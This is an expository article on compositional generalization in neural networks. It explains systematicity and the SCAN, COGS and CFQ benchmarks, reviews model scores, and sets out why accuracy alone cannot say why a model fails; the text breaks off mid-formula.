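# Compositional generalization in neural networks: why behavioural benchmarks show when models fail but not why

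## What compositional generalization is and what counts as explaining a failure

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A person who learns what "to dax" means can immediately understand "dax twice", because she already knows what "twice" means. Lake and Baroni (2018) used this example in *Generalization without Systematicity* and gave neural networks an equivalent task. They trained the networks on thousands of commands such as "run twice" and "look twice", but on "jump" only by itself. When given "jump twice", the networks almost always produced the wrong output.

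Researchers measure compositional generalization with benchmarks such as SCAN (Lake and Baroni's set of commands), COGS and CFQ, which keep certain combinations out of the training data and then test a network on them. Scores have risen since 2018, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that many Transformers now reach good to perfect accuracy on tests of this kind. But a score only counts right and wrong outputs. To explain a failure, we need to know what the network should have done with the parts and what kind of explanation we want.

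### The principle of compositionality

The benchmarks rest on the principle of compositionality, an old idea from logic and linguistics that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. The usual argument for it, which goes back at least to the logician Gottlob Frege, starts from the fact that people understand sentences they have never encountered. They must work out the meaning from something they already know, and the only plausible candidates are the words and the way the sentence combines them.

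The logician Richard Montague gave the principle a mathematical form in 1970. He treated meaning as a homomorphism, a map from one system to another that preserves the operations of the first. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, write it as

[e1 ∘ e2] = [e1] • [e2]

Here e1 and e2 are expressions, the square brackets stand for "the meaning of", ∘ combines expressions and • combines meanings. Suppose that the meaning of a command is the sequence of actions that carries it out, and that ∘ joins two commands with the word "then". If [look] is LOOK and [walk] is WALK, then • puts one sequence after the other, and [look then walk] is LOOK WALK. Interpreting the joined command gives the same result as interpreting each command separately and joining their meanings. The meaning of "twice" is an operation,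 repeating a sequence, which • applies to the meaning of the command before it. So [jump twice] is JUMP JUMP, and anyone who understands "twice" and has learned that [dax] is DAX can work out that [dax twice] is DAX DAX.

In Montague's more general version, each grammatical rule F builds an expression from k parts and has a matching operation G on meanings. The function m, which assigns meanings to expressions, satisfies m(F(e1, …, ek)) = G(m(e1), …, m(ek)).

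The requirement that the meaning of a whole be a function of its structure and the meanings of its parts is weak on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) describes a variant of English that swaps the meanings of two sentences, one about the colour of elephants and one about the murder of Julius Caesar, but is otherwise unchanged. If English satisfies the requirement, so does the variant, because some function, however strange, still leads from the parts and structure to the whole. A command language in which "run twice" means RUN RUN and "jump twice" means WALK could satisfy it too. Treating JUMP JUMP as the right answer requires the further assumption that "twice" makes the same simple contribution wherever it occurs.

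Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, draw two consequences for the study of networks. First, the principle of compositionality is empty without a theory of syntax and a theory of meaning, because a scheme that treats every sentence as one indivisible part with its own meaning satisfies it. SCAN's designers avoided this problem by writing both the grammar and the interpretation rules, so every command has exactly one correct output. The second consequence is harder to avoid, because the principle is about languages and does not specify what would make a speaker or a network compositional.

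An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives three terms that help describe that gap. *Process* compositionality means that people carry out the computations a compositional analysis describes. *State* compositionality requires only that such an analysis of the expression exists, whether or not anybody performs it. For example, "Better late than never" can be analysed word by word, but a speaker may well have stored the phrase whole. *Outcome* compositionality means that inputs and outputs look compositional, with no claim about what happens in between. Accuracy on a benchmark is primarily evidence of outcome compositionality.

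### Systematicity, in minds and in outputs

Most of the modern argument over neural networks goes back to a claim about process. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* criticized connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple connected units. They argued mainly from systematicity, which *On the Systematicity of Language and Thought* roughly formulates as the claim that a person who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

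Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. Someone who learned that way could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers don't have such gaps. They argue that this is because the two sentences are made of the same parts, and that thoughts must work the same way, so the mental representation of John's loving Mary has to contain the same constituents as that of Mary's loving John. They also describe a mind that stores the first thought as a bundle of atomic features, "John-as-agent", "loves" and "Mary-as-patient". Nothing in such a mind connects "John-as-agent" with "John-as-patient", so its ability to think one thought gives no reason to expect that it can think the other.

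Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim is about what a network's architecture can explain, not whether networks will fail tests of recombination. They grant that one can wire up a network that infers P both from "P and Q" and from "P and Q and R". But they object that one can just as easily wire up a network that makes only one of these inferences, so the architecture does not explain why people can always make both. They also grant that a network could implement a system of structured symbols, much as a computer's circuits implement a program, but then the symbols would explain the ability. A SCAN score, whether high or low, therefore does not settle whether they are right.

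The premise that understanding is systematic has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". Systematicity presupposes that words fall into non-overlapping classes, which is true by construction in SCAN but is a bold empirical hypothesis about English. The encyclopedia also describes a case in which systematic understanding may not rest on a compositional code. In chess notation, "Bb5" records that a bishop moves to b5, but not which bishop or where it came from. Readers work out the rest from the starting position and the earlier moves.

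*Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) argues that later work has blurred Fodor and Pylyshyn's notion of systematicity. A system shows *behavioural systematicity* if its outputs are correct across systematic recombinations of the parts. It shows *representational systematicity* if it internally encodes the parts and their combination in a consistent, reusable way. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued about representations, whereas most benchmarks test behaviour.

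Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, distinguished three grades of behavioural generalization according to how new the test items are.

- *Weak systematicity* covers new sentences in which every word stands in a position it also occupied somewhere in training. A learner who has met "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim" copes with "Mary loves John".
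- *Quasi-systematicity* extends this to sentences inside sentences. The learner copes with "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", provided that a simple sentence such as "Jane saw Tom" has already shown "Tom" as an object.
- *Strong systematicity* covers words in positions where they never occurred in training. A child at the zoo hears "look at the otter" and "this is an otter", and soon says that this otter is chasing the other one. She has never heard the word as a subject.

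Hadley's 1992 definition of the strong level requires only simple sentences, but Vegner and colleagues, working from his later statement of it, also include embedded sentences.

The grades matter because a network can score highly on a test that shows only weak systematicity. Hadley looked at a network by St. John and McClelland that assigned the right meaning to 97 percent of 250 new sentences, after training on the other 1,750 sentences of a small artificial language. The language had ten nouns and ten verbs, and each noun filled each noun position in a tenth of the 2,000 sentences, or 200. A noun could be missing from a position in training only if all 200 of those sentences were among the 250 test sentences. If the split was random, as Hadley inferred, the network almost certainly encountered every noun in every position during training, so the test could show no more than weak systematicity.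 Giving "dax twice" to someone who has met "dax" only on its own tests strong systematicity.

### What happens inside a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. At each training step, a program feeds in an input, compares the network's output with the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Lake and Baroni trained each network for 100,000 steps. Poor performance on new inputs counts as a failure to generalize only if the network has learned from its training examples. Their simplest recurrent networks got fewer than 1.5 percent of new commands right, but did just as badly on the commands they had trained on, so they had not learned the task.

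Inputs and outputs are sequences of *tokens*, here words and actions. In the classic design, an *encoder* reads the command one word at a time and turns it into a list of numbers, and a *decoder* turns that list into actions. At each step, the decoder scores every possible token, typically emits the one with the highest score, and uses that token as part of its input for the next step. It stops when it emits an *end-of-sequence token*. The correct output for "jump twice" therefore takes three steps (JUMP, JUMP, end), and a decoder that stops after the first JUMP gets the command wrong.

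Networks compute in *layers*, each working on the results of the one below. The list of numbers that a layer holds at a given position in the sequence is a *hidden state*. Lake and Baroni's best overall network had two layers of 200 units, so each layer held 200 numbers at every word. It was a recurrent network, which processes the words in order and carries its hidden state from one to the next. A Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes the positions of its input in parallel and moves information between them with *attention heads*. For every position, each head computes how much weight to give the other positions it can draw on, then mixes in information from them in those proportions. Some Transformers, including An and Du's, have no separate encoder and use a single stack of layers to take in the command and continue it with the output.

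Before training, a program fills the network's weights with random numbers. A number called the *random seed* determines these starting values. Two networks with the same design and training data can behave differently because their seeds differ, so Lake and Baroni trained each of their 180 configurations five times.

### Three meanings of "why did it fail?"

According to An and Du, a behavioural test can show that a network has failed, but it does little to explain the failure "at the representational level". That qualification matters because there are other kinds of explanation, which Lake and Baroni's "jump" failure can illustrate.

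One can explain a failure with a fact about the training data or the task. Lake and Baroni ran the same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump", again showing the command only in isolation, and many networks then handled most of the new combinations. Their explanation is that the action LTURN appears in the outputs of many other commands ("walk left" is LTURN WALK), whereas the action JUMP occurs in training only as the output of "jump". The comparison doesn't fully isolate this difference, because the words "turn" and "left" also appear in other combinations and "jump" does not. Still, it points to something in the data that affects generalization, and they found it without examining hidden states.

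A different answer describes what the trained network computes. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) links the failure to the network's representation of the new verb, which does not resemble those of verbs like "run" and "look". What the network learned to do with known verbs followed by "again" or "twice" therefore does not transfer to the new one. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) takes the same approach, using interference, the degree to which a network's internal encodings of different features overlap, to predict which SCAN commands the network will get wrong. Such answers need care because, as Vegner and colleagues point out, a network may fail either because it lacks systematic representations or because a later stage of processing does not use the ones it has.

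A data explanation and a computational explanation can both be true of one failure. For example, "jump" may have an odd hidden state because it occurred only on its own in training. The data explanation can help researchers choose which examples to add, while the computational explanation can help them decide where in the network to look and what to change there.

The remaining explanation, and by far the most ambitious, is a limit of the architecture. Either no setting of the weights would work, or training could not be expected to find one that does. The second claim can be true even if the first is false. Hupkes and colleagues describe an experiment by Liška and colleagues in which networks had to apply memorized lookup tables one after another. Of many networks that differed in their random starting weights, only a very small fraction behaved compositionally. These few successes show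 that the architecture can produce the right behaviour on that task, but not why training so rarely achieves it. The cause may again be the data, or it may be the training procedure itself.

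## What SCAN, COGS and CFQ measure and what models scored

COGS and CFQ, like SCAN, come from rules that generate inputs together with their correct outputs. Their designers then divided these pairs into training and test items so that certain combinations are missing or rare in training. Such a division is called a *split*, and one dataset can have many. A test is *in-distribution* if its items come from the same random draw as the training items, and *out-of-distribution* if they differ systematically from the training items.

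The usual score is *exact-match accuracy*, the share of test items for which the whole output matches the correct one. If the correct output is 24 actions long, an answer with one wrong action counts the same as an answer with all 24 wrong.

### SCAN

SCAN has a vocabulary of 13 words. Five are verbs ("walk", "look", "run", "jump" and "turn"). The others give a direction ("left", "right"), a way of turning ("opposite", "around"), a number of repetitions ("twice", "thrice") or an order ("and", "after"). The network has to translate each command into a sequence made up of six possible actions (WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN).

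One of Lake and Baroni's examples is "jump opposite left after walk around left". The word "after" means the second half of the command is carried out first. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times, which gives LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice, to face backwards, and then jumping, which gives LTURN LTURN JUMP. The correct output is the walking sequence followed by the jumping sequence, 11 actions in all.

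The grammar has no recursion (no rule that can apply inside its own result), so the number of commands is finite. There are 34 commands without repetitions or joining words, such as "run", "turn left" and "jump around right". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. "And" or "after" can then join any two of the 102, which adds 2 × 102² = 20,808, for a total of 20,910.

On a random split, with 80 percent of the commands used for training, Lake and Baroni's best network got 99.8 percent of the test commands right. They also retrained the network design that did best across all their experiments on much less data. It got about 93 percent right when trained on 4 percent of the commands, about 54 percent with 2 percent, and about 5 percent with 1 percent. But a random split requires little recombination. Even in the 2 percent condition, every test command without "and"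 or "after" also occurred in training, on average eight times. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this split tests only weak systematicity, the lowest of Hadley's three grades.

For the length split, Lake and Baroni trained networks on all 16,990 commands that require up to 22 actions and tested them on the remaining 3,920, which require between 24 and 48. For example, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" takes 25 actions. All its words and modifiers occur in training, but no training command requires such a long output. The best network got 20.8 percent of the test commands right.

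The other two splits show one command, "turn left" or "jump", only in isolation during training. The best results were 90.3 percent for "turn left" and 1.2 percent for "jump". In both cases the bare command made up about a tenth of all training presentations, so the network had plenty of opportunity to learn what the command meant on its own.

The "turn left" test contains 1,208 commands, all built from "turn left", "turn left twice" and "turn left thrice", alone or joined to something else. A count from the grammar gives 7,706 commands for the "jump" test, because "jump" also combines with "left", "right", "opposite" and "around". This wider range of combinations can't explain much of the lower score on the "jump" test. In a typical run of their best overall design, Lake and Baroni found only two correct answers in the whole test, both for commands that begin with a plain "jump" and then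 join a different action to it. The network failed on "jump twice" as well as on the elaborate commands.

Later researchers split the same commands in other ways. *Rearranging the Familiar* introduced a split that withholds "around right" from training but includes "around left" and "right". A network can solve it only if it treats "left" and "right" as words of the same kind.

### COGS

SCAN covers very little of English grammar. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to natural language by asking networks to translate English sentences into *logical forms*, formal expressions that stand for the sentences' meanings. They estimate that the sentence types in their grammar account for 70 to 80 percent of the sentences in ordinary English text. One training pair is

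A hedgehog ate the cake → *cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)

The number after each x is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, so x1 is the hedgehog, x2 the eating and x4 the cake. The asterisk marks a noun that came with "the". The formula means that there is an eating event whose agent (the one who acts) is the hedgehog and whose theme (the thing acted on) is the cake.

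In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject. In the test, it appears as an object, in sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". The correct output is `*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)`. The predicates and the pattern appear in training, so only the pairing of "hedgehog" with the theme role is new.

The training set has 24,155 items: 24,000 sentences drawn at random from the grammar, 140 single words with their meanings, and 15 examples that each introduce a word for one test, as the hedgehog sentence does. Kim and Linzen gave only one such example per case because experiments with children suggest that people need very few. They generated 1,000 test sentences for each of 21 generalization cases. COGS tests one trained network on all the cases, whereas SCAN has a separate training set for every split.

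Eighteen of the cases require *lexical generalization*, which means using a familiar word in a familiar structure where it did not occur in training. The hedgehog case is one. Another gives a verb only in the active voice ("The crocodile blessed William") and tests it in the passive ("A muffin was blessed"). The remaining three require *structural generalization*, in which a familiar phrase structure has to go somewhere new:

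- Training contains objects with a modifier, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the test contains subjects with a modifier, as in "The cake on the table burned".
- Training contains clauses inside clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced") up to a depth of two, and the test goes from three to twelve.
- The test also extends chains of prepositional phrases ("the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor") from two to between three and twelve.

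Kim and Linzen trained a Transformer and two versions of the LSTM, the type of recurrent network that had done best overall on SCAN. All three scored 96 to 99 percent on an in-distribution test. On the generalization cases, the Transformer averaged 35 percent, the LSTM that read sentences in one direction averaged 32 percent, and the LSTM that read them in both directions averaged 16 percent. A Transformer with five times as many weights did no better.

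The standard deviation of these scores across five random seeds was 6 to 8 percentage points, while in-distribution scores hardly varied. The bidirectional LSTM averaged 16% with a standard deviation of 8 points, so one seed could easily produce a network three times as accurate as another. A single training run is so weak evidence about an architecture, and a difference of a few points between two architectures may be due only to the choice of seeds.

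The gap between structural and lexical cases was wider still. Every architecture scored at or near zero on the structural cases, and the few successes all came from chains of prepositional phrases at depth three, the shallowest depth in the test. Scores on the lexical cases were higher overall but varied widely. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) regroups the Transformer's results on these cases. Accuracy ranged from 38 to 99 percent on the six cases in which a verb changes its pattern, such as from active to passive, and from 30 to 87 percent on the seven in which a noun moves to a new role. On the other five, where the network had seen the word only in isolation, accuracy was between 0 and 17 percent. Those five are the COGS cases most similar to SCAN's "jump" split, and networks did almost as badly on them.

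A network that got every lexical item right and every structural item wrong would still score 18/21, or 86 percent, on COGS overall.

### CFQ and compound divergence

The designers of SCAN and COGS chose by hand which combinations to withhold. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted a way to measure how compositionally demanding a split is, and to build splits that are as demanding as possible. They used a dataset of their own, Compositional Freebase Questions or CFQ, which pairs 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, with database queries that would answer them. A short example is "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands in for a name. The correct output is

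select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}

Keysers and colleagues generated CFQ with 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN, and recorded which rules produced each question. They call a single rule an *atom* and a combination of rules used in a question's derivation a *compound*. A fair but demanding test should have nearly the same mix of atoms as the training set but a very different mix of compounds.

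To compare two mixes, let p_k be the share of item k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The *Chernoff coefficient* measures how much they overlap:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

It is 1 if the two mixes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Divergence is 1 minus this overlap. *Atom divergence* applies it to the atoms with α = 0.5, and *compound divergence* applies it to the compounds with α = 0.1:

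D_A = 1 − C_0.5(atoms in training ‖ atoms in test)

D_C = 1 − C_0.1(compounds in training ‖ compounds in test)

The formulas can be applied to a toy case with four atoms, A, B, X and Y, where each example is a pair of atoms. The training set is AX and BY, and the test set is AY and BX. To borrow an illustration from Keysers and colleagues, A could be "Who … Inception?", B "Did Christopher Nolan … Goldfinger?", X "direct" and Y "produce". The training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test questions swap the verbs.

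Each atom makes up a quarter of the training set and a quarter of the test set. Every term in the sum for atoms is therefore (1/4)^0.5 × (1/4)^0.5 = 1/4, the four terms add up to 1, and atom divergence is 0. The compounds AX and BY each make up half of the training set and don't appear in the test set, and the reverse is true of AY and BX. Every term in the sum for compounds therefore contains a zero, so the overlap is 0 and compound divergence is 1.

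The small exponent on the training shares makes the measure very sensitive to whether a compound occurs in training at all. If two out of every hundred training examples are AY, and the rest are divided equally between AX and BY, atom divergence stays practically zero. But AY contributes 0.02^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or about 0.36, so compound divergence drops from 1 to 0.64. With an exponent of 0.5, it would drop only to 0.9. Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1 because they thought whether a combination appears in training matters more than exactly how often.

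Real questions contain many overlapping compounds, so Keysers and colleagues avoid double counting by giving little weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside one particular larger compound. Their algorithm builds a split by adding examples one at a time to the training or test set, choosing each one to keep the divergences close to their targets. For their hardest splits, called *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) splits, they allow an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and maximize compound divergence. This method reached a compound divergence of about 0.7 on CFQ and about 0.74 on SCAN, whereas splitting SCAN by output length gives only 0.44.

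An LSTM with attention, a Transformer and a Universal Transformer (a variant that applies the same layer repeatedly) scored between 97.4 and 98.5 percent on a random split of CFQ. On the MCD splits, with about 96,000 training questions, they averaged 14.9, 17.9 and 18.9 percent respectively. On SCAN, their accuracy fell from almost 100 percent on a random split to 6.1, 1.1 and 1.2 percent on the MCD splits.

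Keysers and colleagues also made splits with intermediate compound divergences, and accuracy fell steadily as divergence rose. On CFQ, differences in compound divergence accounted for 81 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy between splits (measured by R²), depending on the architecture. The difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11 to 22 percent. This connects failure to a measurable property of the data, which is notable for a purely behavioural experiment, but averages over whole splits do not show which of the many compounds that differ between training and test caused a network's errors. Kim and Linzen add that a split made this way need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference, whereas every combination that COGS tests has a known description and never occurred in training.

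In *-CFQ, Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers on up to nearly 900,000 questions while keeping the network's size and the number of training steps fixed. More data of the same kind helped, but even at a moderate compound divergence of 0.2, error rates remained about ten times as high as on a random split.

### Where the scores stand in 2025 and 2026

These results are all six to eight years old. Newer results come from large pretrained models, small networks trained from scratch, and systems built specifically for compositional tasks.

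A *pretrained* model has learned from a large body of text before training on a benchmark. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, trained two such models, T5 and BART, on SCAN and COGS. T5 got 95.0 percent on SCAN's "jump" test and BART got 0.4 percent, while networks trained from scratch got less than half a percent. Pretraining can evidently remove the best-known failure on SCAN, but it doesn't always.

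The most direct recent comparison covers all three benchmarks. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, two openly available language models with roughly eight and seven billion weights. They first applied ordinary *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on the benchmark's own examples and rewards it for predicting each token of the correct output. They then added *reinforcement learning*, which judges complete outputs. For each training input, the model generates eight answers, each answer i receives a reward r_i, and the training program computes

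A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. It then makes answers with a positive A more probable and answers with a negative A less probable. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, and two of the eight are correct, each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, there is nothing to learn from, which helps to explain why Fu and Liu found the method unstable without fine-tuning first. They also tried a second reward that gives partial credit for the right primitives (the smallest meaningful units, such as JUMP) and for the right arrangement of them.

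The table compares these results with the earlier ones. For Llama and Qwen, it gives accuracy after fine-tuning and then after reinforcement learning with whichever reward worked better.

| Test | Best in the original paper | T5, Sun and colleagues | Llama, Fu and Liu | Qwen, Fu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 1.2 | 95.0 | not tested | not tested |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3 | 70.3 | 69.0 → 71.5 | 78.1 → 79.1 |
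| SCAN, length | 20.8 | 14.1 | 11.9 → 23.4 | 18.4 → 22.7 |
| COGS, generalization | 35 | 82.9 | 81.1 → 83.9 | 82.1 → 83.2 |
| CFQ, average of MCD splits | 18.9 | not tested | 81.1 → 83.9 | 78.7 → 80.8 |

Scores have risen most on CFQ, from under 20 percent to over 80 on its MCD splits. Most of that gain was already present after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added two or three points. Since the new models differ from the old ones in size, architecture and pretraining data, the comparison doesn't show which of these raised the scores. Pretraining raises another problem, because nobody has a full record of which words and combinations the models have already seen.

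Scores on the SCAN length split have barely improved. Llama's 23.4 percent is the best figure in its row, and a recurrent network with a single layer of 50 units got 20.8 percent in 2018. On "turn left", neither Llama nor Qwen, both billion-weight models, matches the small recurrent network's 90.3 percent. Lake and Baroni's figures are the best of 180 configurations, which makes the older networks look somewhat better than they were, but the comparison still shows that a model can be far better at language in general without being better at a particular kind of recombination. Llama and Qwen are mid-sized models from 2024, so we can't infer from their scores how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

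The COGS scores are harder to interpret. They are just below the 86 percent that a network would get if it generalized perfectly in the lexical cases and never in the structural ones, but an average can't show whether that happened. Fu and Liu also list 3,000 test items for COGS, which is the size of its in-distribution test set, while its generalization set has 21,000. T5 got 99.7 percent on the in-distribution test, so scores in the low eighties fit the generalization set much better, and Fu and Liu may have used a sample of it.

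SLOG, a 2023 extension of COGS with 17 structural categories, gives better evidence on structure. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) lists the scores of earlier models as 40.6 percent for T5, 40.1 for LLaMA and 27.1 for a Transformer trained from scratch. On subjects with a prepositional modifier, the case that COGS introduced, T5 scored 0.8 percent, LLaMA 28.9 and the Transformer 0. All three scored 0 on relative clauses nested in the middle of one another to a depth of five or more. Pretraining therefore helped with structure much less than the overall COGS scores might suggest.

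AM-Parser scored highest in Wei's comparison, at 70.8 percent. It uses a neural network to assign a type to each word and hand-written rules to combine the types. Wei's own system, which learns its combination rules, scored 67.3 percent. It also failed completely on subjects with a prepositional modifier.

Another way to use a large model is to put examples in its prompt without changing its weights. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested this on SCAN and other tasks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, were less accurate on SCAN when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly, even though the task breaks down neatly into steps.

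Small Transformers trained from scratch still have the original difficulties unless researchers change the data. In *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) automatically extracted templates with empty slots, such as "_ around _ twice", from SCAN's training commands and rewrote the data using them. A four-layer Transformer trained on the rewritten data reached 47.8 percent on "jump", up from practically nothing, and about 20 percent on "around right". This is a large improvement, but the model still gets about half of the "jump" commands wrong, even though SCAN's commands use only 13 words.

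Changing the training data had a larger effect on COGS. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports that a Transformer's accuracy on structural generalization rose from about 2 percent to above 90 percent when the training data built phrases of the relevant type in a wider variety of ways. A near-zero score on the original benchmark therefore does not prove that a Transformer cannot learn the structure.

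Specialized systems have done well on SCAN and COGS for years. Katrapati and Shrivastava list many that reach near-perfect accuracy by adding recombined training examples, separating syntax from word meaning, or including symbolic components. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent one, MIRAGE, which combines a Transformer of only 1.19 million weights with a component that handles explicit rules. The rule component extracts rewriting rules from examples, works out which must apply first, and adds them to the Transformer's input. The Transformer, trained on an endless supply of random grammars but never on SCAN, then breaks the command down by one step. The rule component replaces the processed part with a single symbol, and the cycle repeats until nothing is left to break down. MIRAGE scores above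 99 percent on every SCAN split that Noviello and colleagues tested.

SCAN is solved as an engineering problem. But MIRAGE's score is weak evidence about whether an ordinary network would discover SCAN's rules by itself, because in MIRAGE a separate component finds the rules and keeps track of how they apply.

### Whether the benchmarks rank models alike

If SCAN, COGS and similar benchmarks all measure one ability, a model that beats its rivals on one should usually beat them on the others. Sun and colleagues tested this with six models: T5, BART, two LSTMs, a Transformer trained from scratch, and Neural-BTG, which has a built-in parser. They used 18 splits from SCAN (including MCD splits), COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, but none from CFQ. GeoQuery and Spider contain questions that people wrote for databases.

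For each pair of splits they computed *concurrence*, using Kendall's τ. Two splits agree on a pair of models if both put the same model ahead. τ is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs of models. Six models make 15 pairs, so nine agreements and six disagreements give a τ of 0.2. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The average concurrence between different splits was 0.22. Some disagreement is inevitable, because even the same split ranks models differently when the random seeds change, but a split's average concurrence with itself was 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, which Sun and colleagues set as their threshold for high agreement. On SCAN's length split, the one-directional LSTM scored slightly higher than T5, at 15.3 percent to 14.1, but on COGS T5 scored far higher, at 82.9 percent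 to 21.3.

Six models is a small number for comparing rankings, and on some splits most of them score near zero. On "jump", five of the six scored below 0.5%, so their order there is mostly chance. Low concurrence between splits might simply reflect these near-zero scores. Sun and colleagues checked for this by comparing the concurrence of each pair of splits with the average score on them, and found practically no correlation (r = 0.026).

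Sun and colleagues also considered whether splits disagree because they test different kinds of generalization, such as to greater length or to new words, but this seems to be at most part of the answer. Splits of the same dataset made in different ways had an average concurrence of 0.38, and splits of different datasets made in the same way had 0.32. When they made a length split for COGS, so that all four datasets had one, the average concurrence among the length splits was only 0.16. Between COGS and SCAN it was 0.01, so how models ranked on longer outputs in one of these benchmarks barely predicted how they ranked in the other.

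## Why the same score can have different causes

Benchmarks may rank the same models differently partly because models reach similar scores in different ways. Accuracy depends only on a network's outputs, and many computations can give the same outputs on a finite test. So we cannot infer which computation a network performs from accuracy alone. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

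Accuracy is also an average, so it leaves out which items the network got right and what its wrong outputs looked like. Suppose two learners are trained on SCAN's length split, where the training set contains every command that takes up to 22 actions. One has stored the output of every training phrase (a command without "and" or "after") and can join any two of them. It has not stored the eight phrases that take 24 actions, such as "jump around left thrice", so it fails on any command that contains one. The other learner has mastered all of SCAN's rules but cannot produce more than 25 actions. By a count from the grammar, the phrase-storing learner would get 776 of the 3,920 test commands right (19.8 percent), and the rule-following learner would get 784 (20.0 percent). The best network in Lake and Baroni's experiments got 20.8 percent.

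A list of correct answers would distinguish these two learners immediately. The rule-following learner can handle "jump around left thrice" but not "walk around left twice and jump around right twice", which takes 32 actions, and the reverse is true of the phrase-storing learner. But item-by-item results can't distinguish every possible cause. SCAN is finite, so a table that listed every command with its output would behave exactly like a system that applied the rules. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to add new words or examine the system's internals.

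### Four ways to fail on "jump twice"

Suppose a network trained on SCAN's "jump" split gives the wrong output for "jump twice". At least four faults could cause this, and they lead to different predictions.

| Fault | Likely output | Other tests | Hidden states | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network does not encode "jump" as an action word | Hard to predict | "Jump" fails with every modifier, as does any other verb that occurred only on its own | The state for "jump" is unlike those for "walk", "run" and "look" | Show "jump" where other verbs occur |
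| It encodes "jump" properly but does not apply "twice" to it | JUMP | "Jump left" works; "jump twice and walk" gives JUMP WALK | The state for "jump" is like those of other verbs, but nothing marks the repetition | Show "twice" with more verbs, or change how the network combines words |
| It forms the right plan but stops too early | JUMP | "Jump twice and walk" gives JUMP or JUMP JUMP | The verb and the repetition are both present, but the end-of-sequence token outscores the second JUMP | Change how the decoder learns to stop |
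| It never learned to produce JUMP after another action | JUMP and then a different action, or different actions throughout | "Jump and walk" works; "walk and jump" does not | The verb and the repetition are both present, but another action outscores JUMP | Let JUMP occur in longer outputs, or link the word directly to the action |

The predictions are idealized, and a real network may have several of these faults at once. Exact-match scoring counts all four as the same error. Reading the output helps, but a network that ignores "twice" and one that stops early both produce a single JUMP. Distinguishing them requires a command that continues after "twice".

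The unrecognized verb and the untrained output position are also easy to confuse, because in this split the word "jump" and the action JUMP both occur in training only on their own. One could separate them by adding a made-up verb, "dax", that means WALK and also occurs in training only on its own. If the network cannot recognize a verb it has met only in isolation, "dax twice" should fail as well. If the problem is that the network has not been trained to produce JUMP in other positions, "dax twice" should work, because WALK occurs in many positions.

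There is some evidence for both faults on SCAN. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, point out that nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is a verb. Their recurrent network with attention got 12.5 percent on the "jump" test. Adding one longer command containing "jump" to the training data raised this to 58.2 percent, and adding sixteen raised it to 98.3 percent. The improvement doesn't show which fault caused the low score, because each added command gave evidence that "jump" is a verb and also showed the network JUMP in a longer output, so the added commands would correct either fault.

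Akyürek and Andreas (2021), in *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, favour an explanation closer to the untrained output position. In their account, a network runs together two facts, that a word goes with a certain output symbol and that this symbol occurred only in outputs of length one. Given a longer input, it then produces symbols that it has seen in longer outputs. Their repair adds a table L that translates single input words into single output symbols. At each step, the probability of producing symbol w becomes

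p(w) = g · p_write(w) + (1 − g) · Σ_j α_j L(x_j, w)

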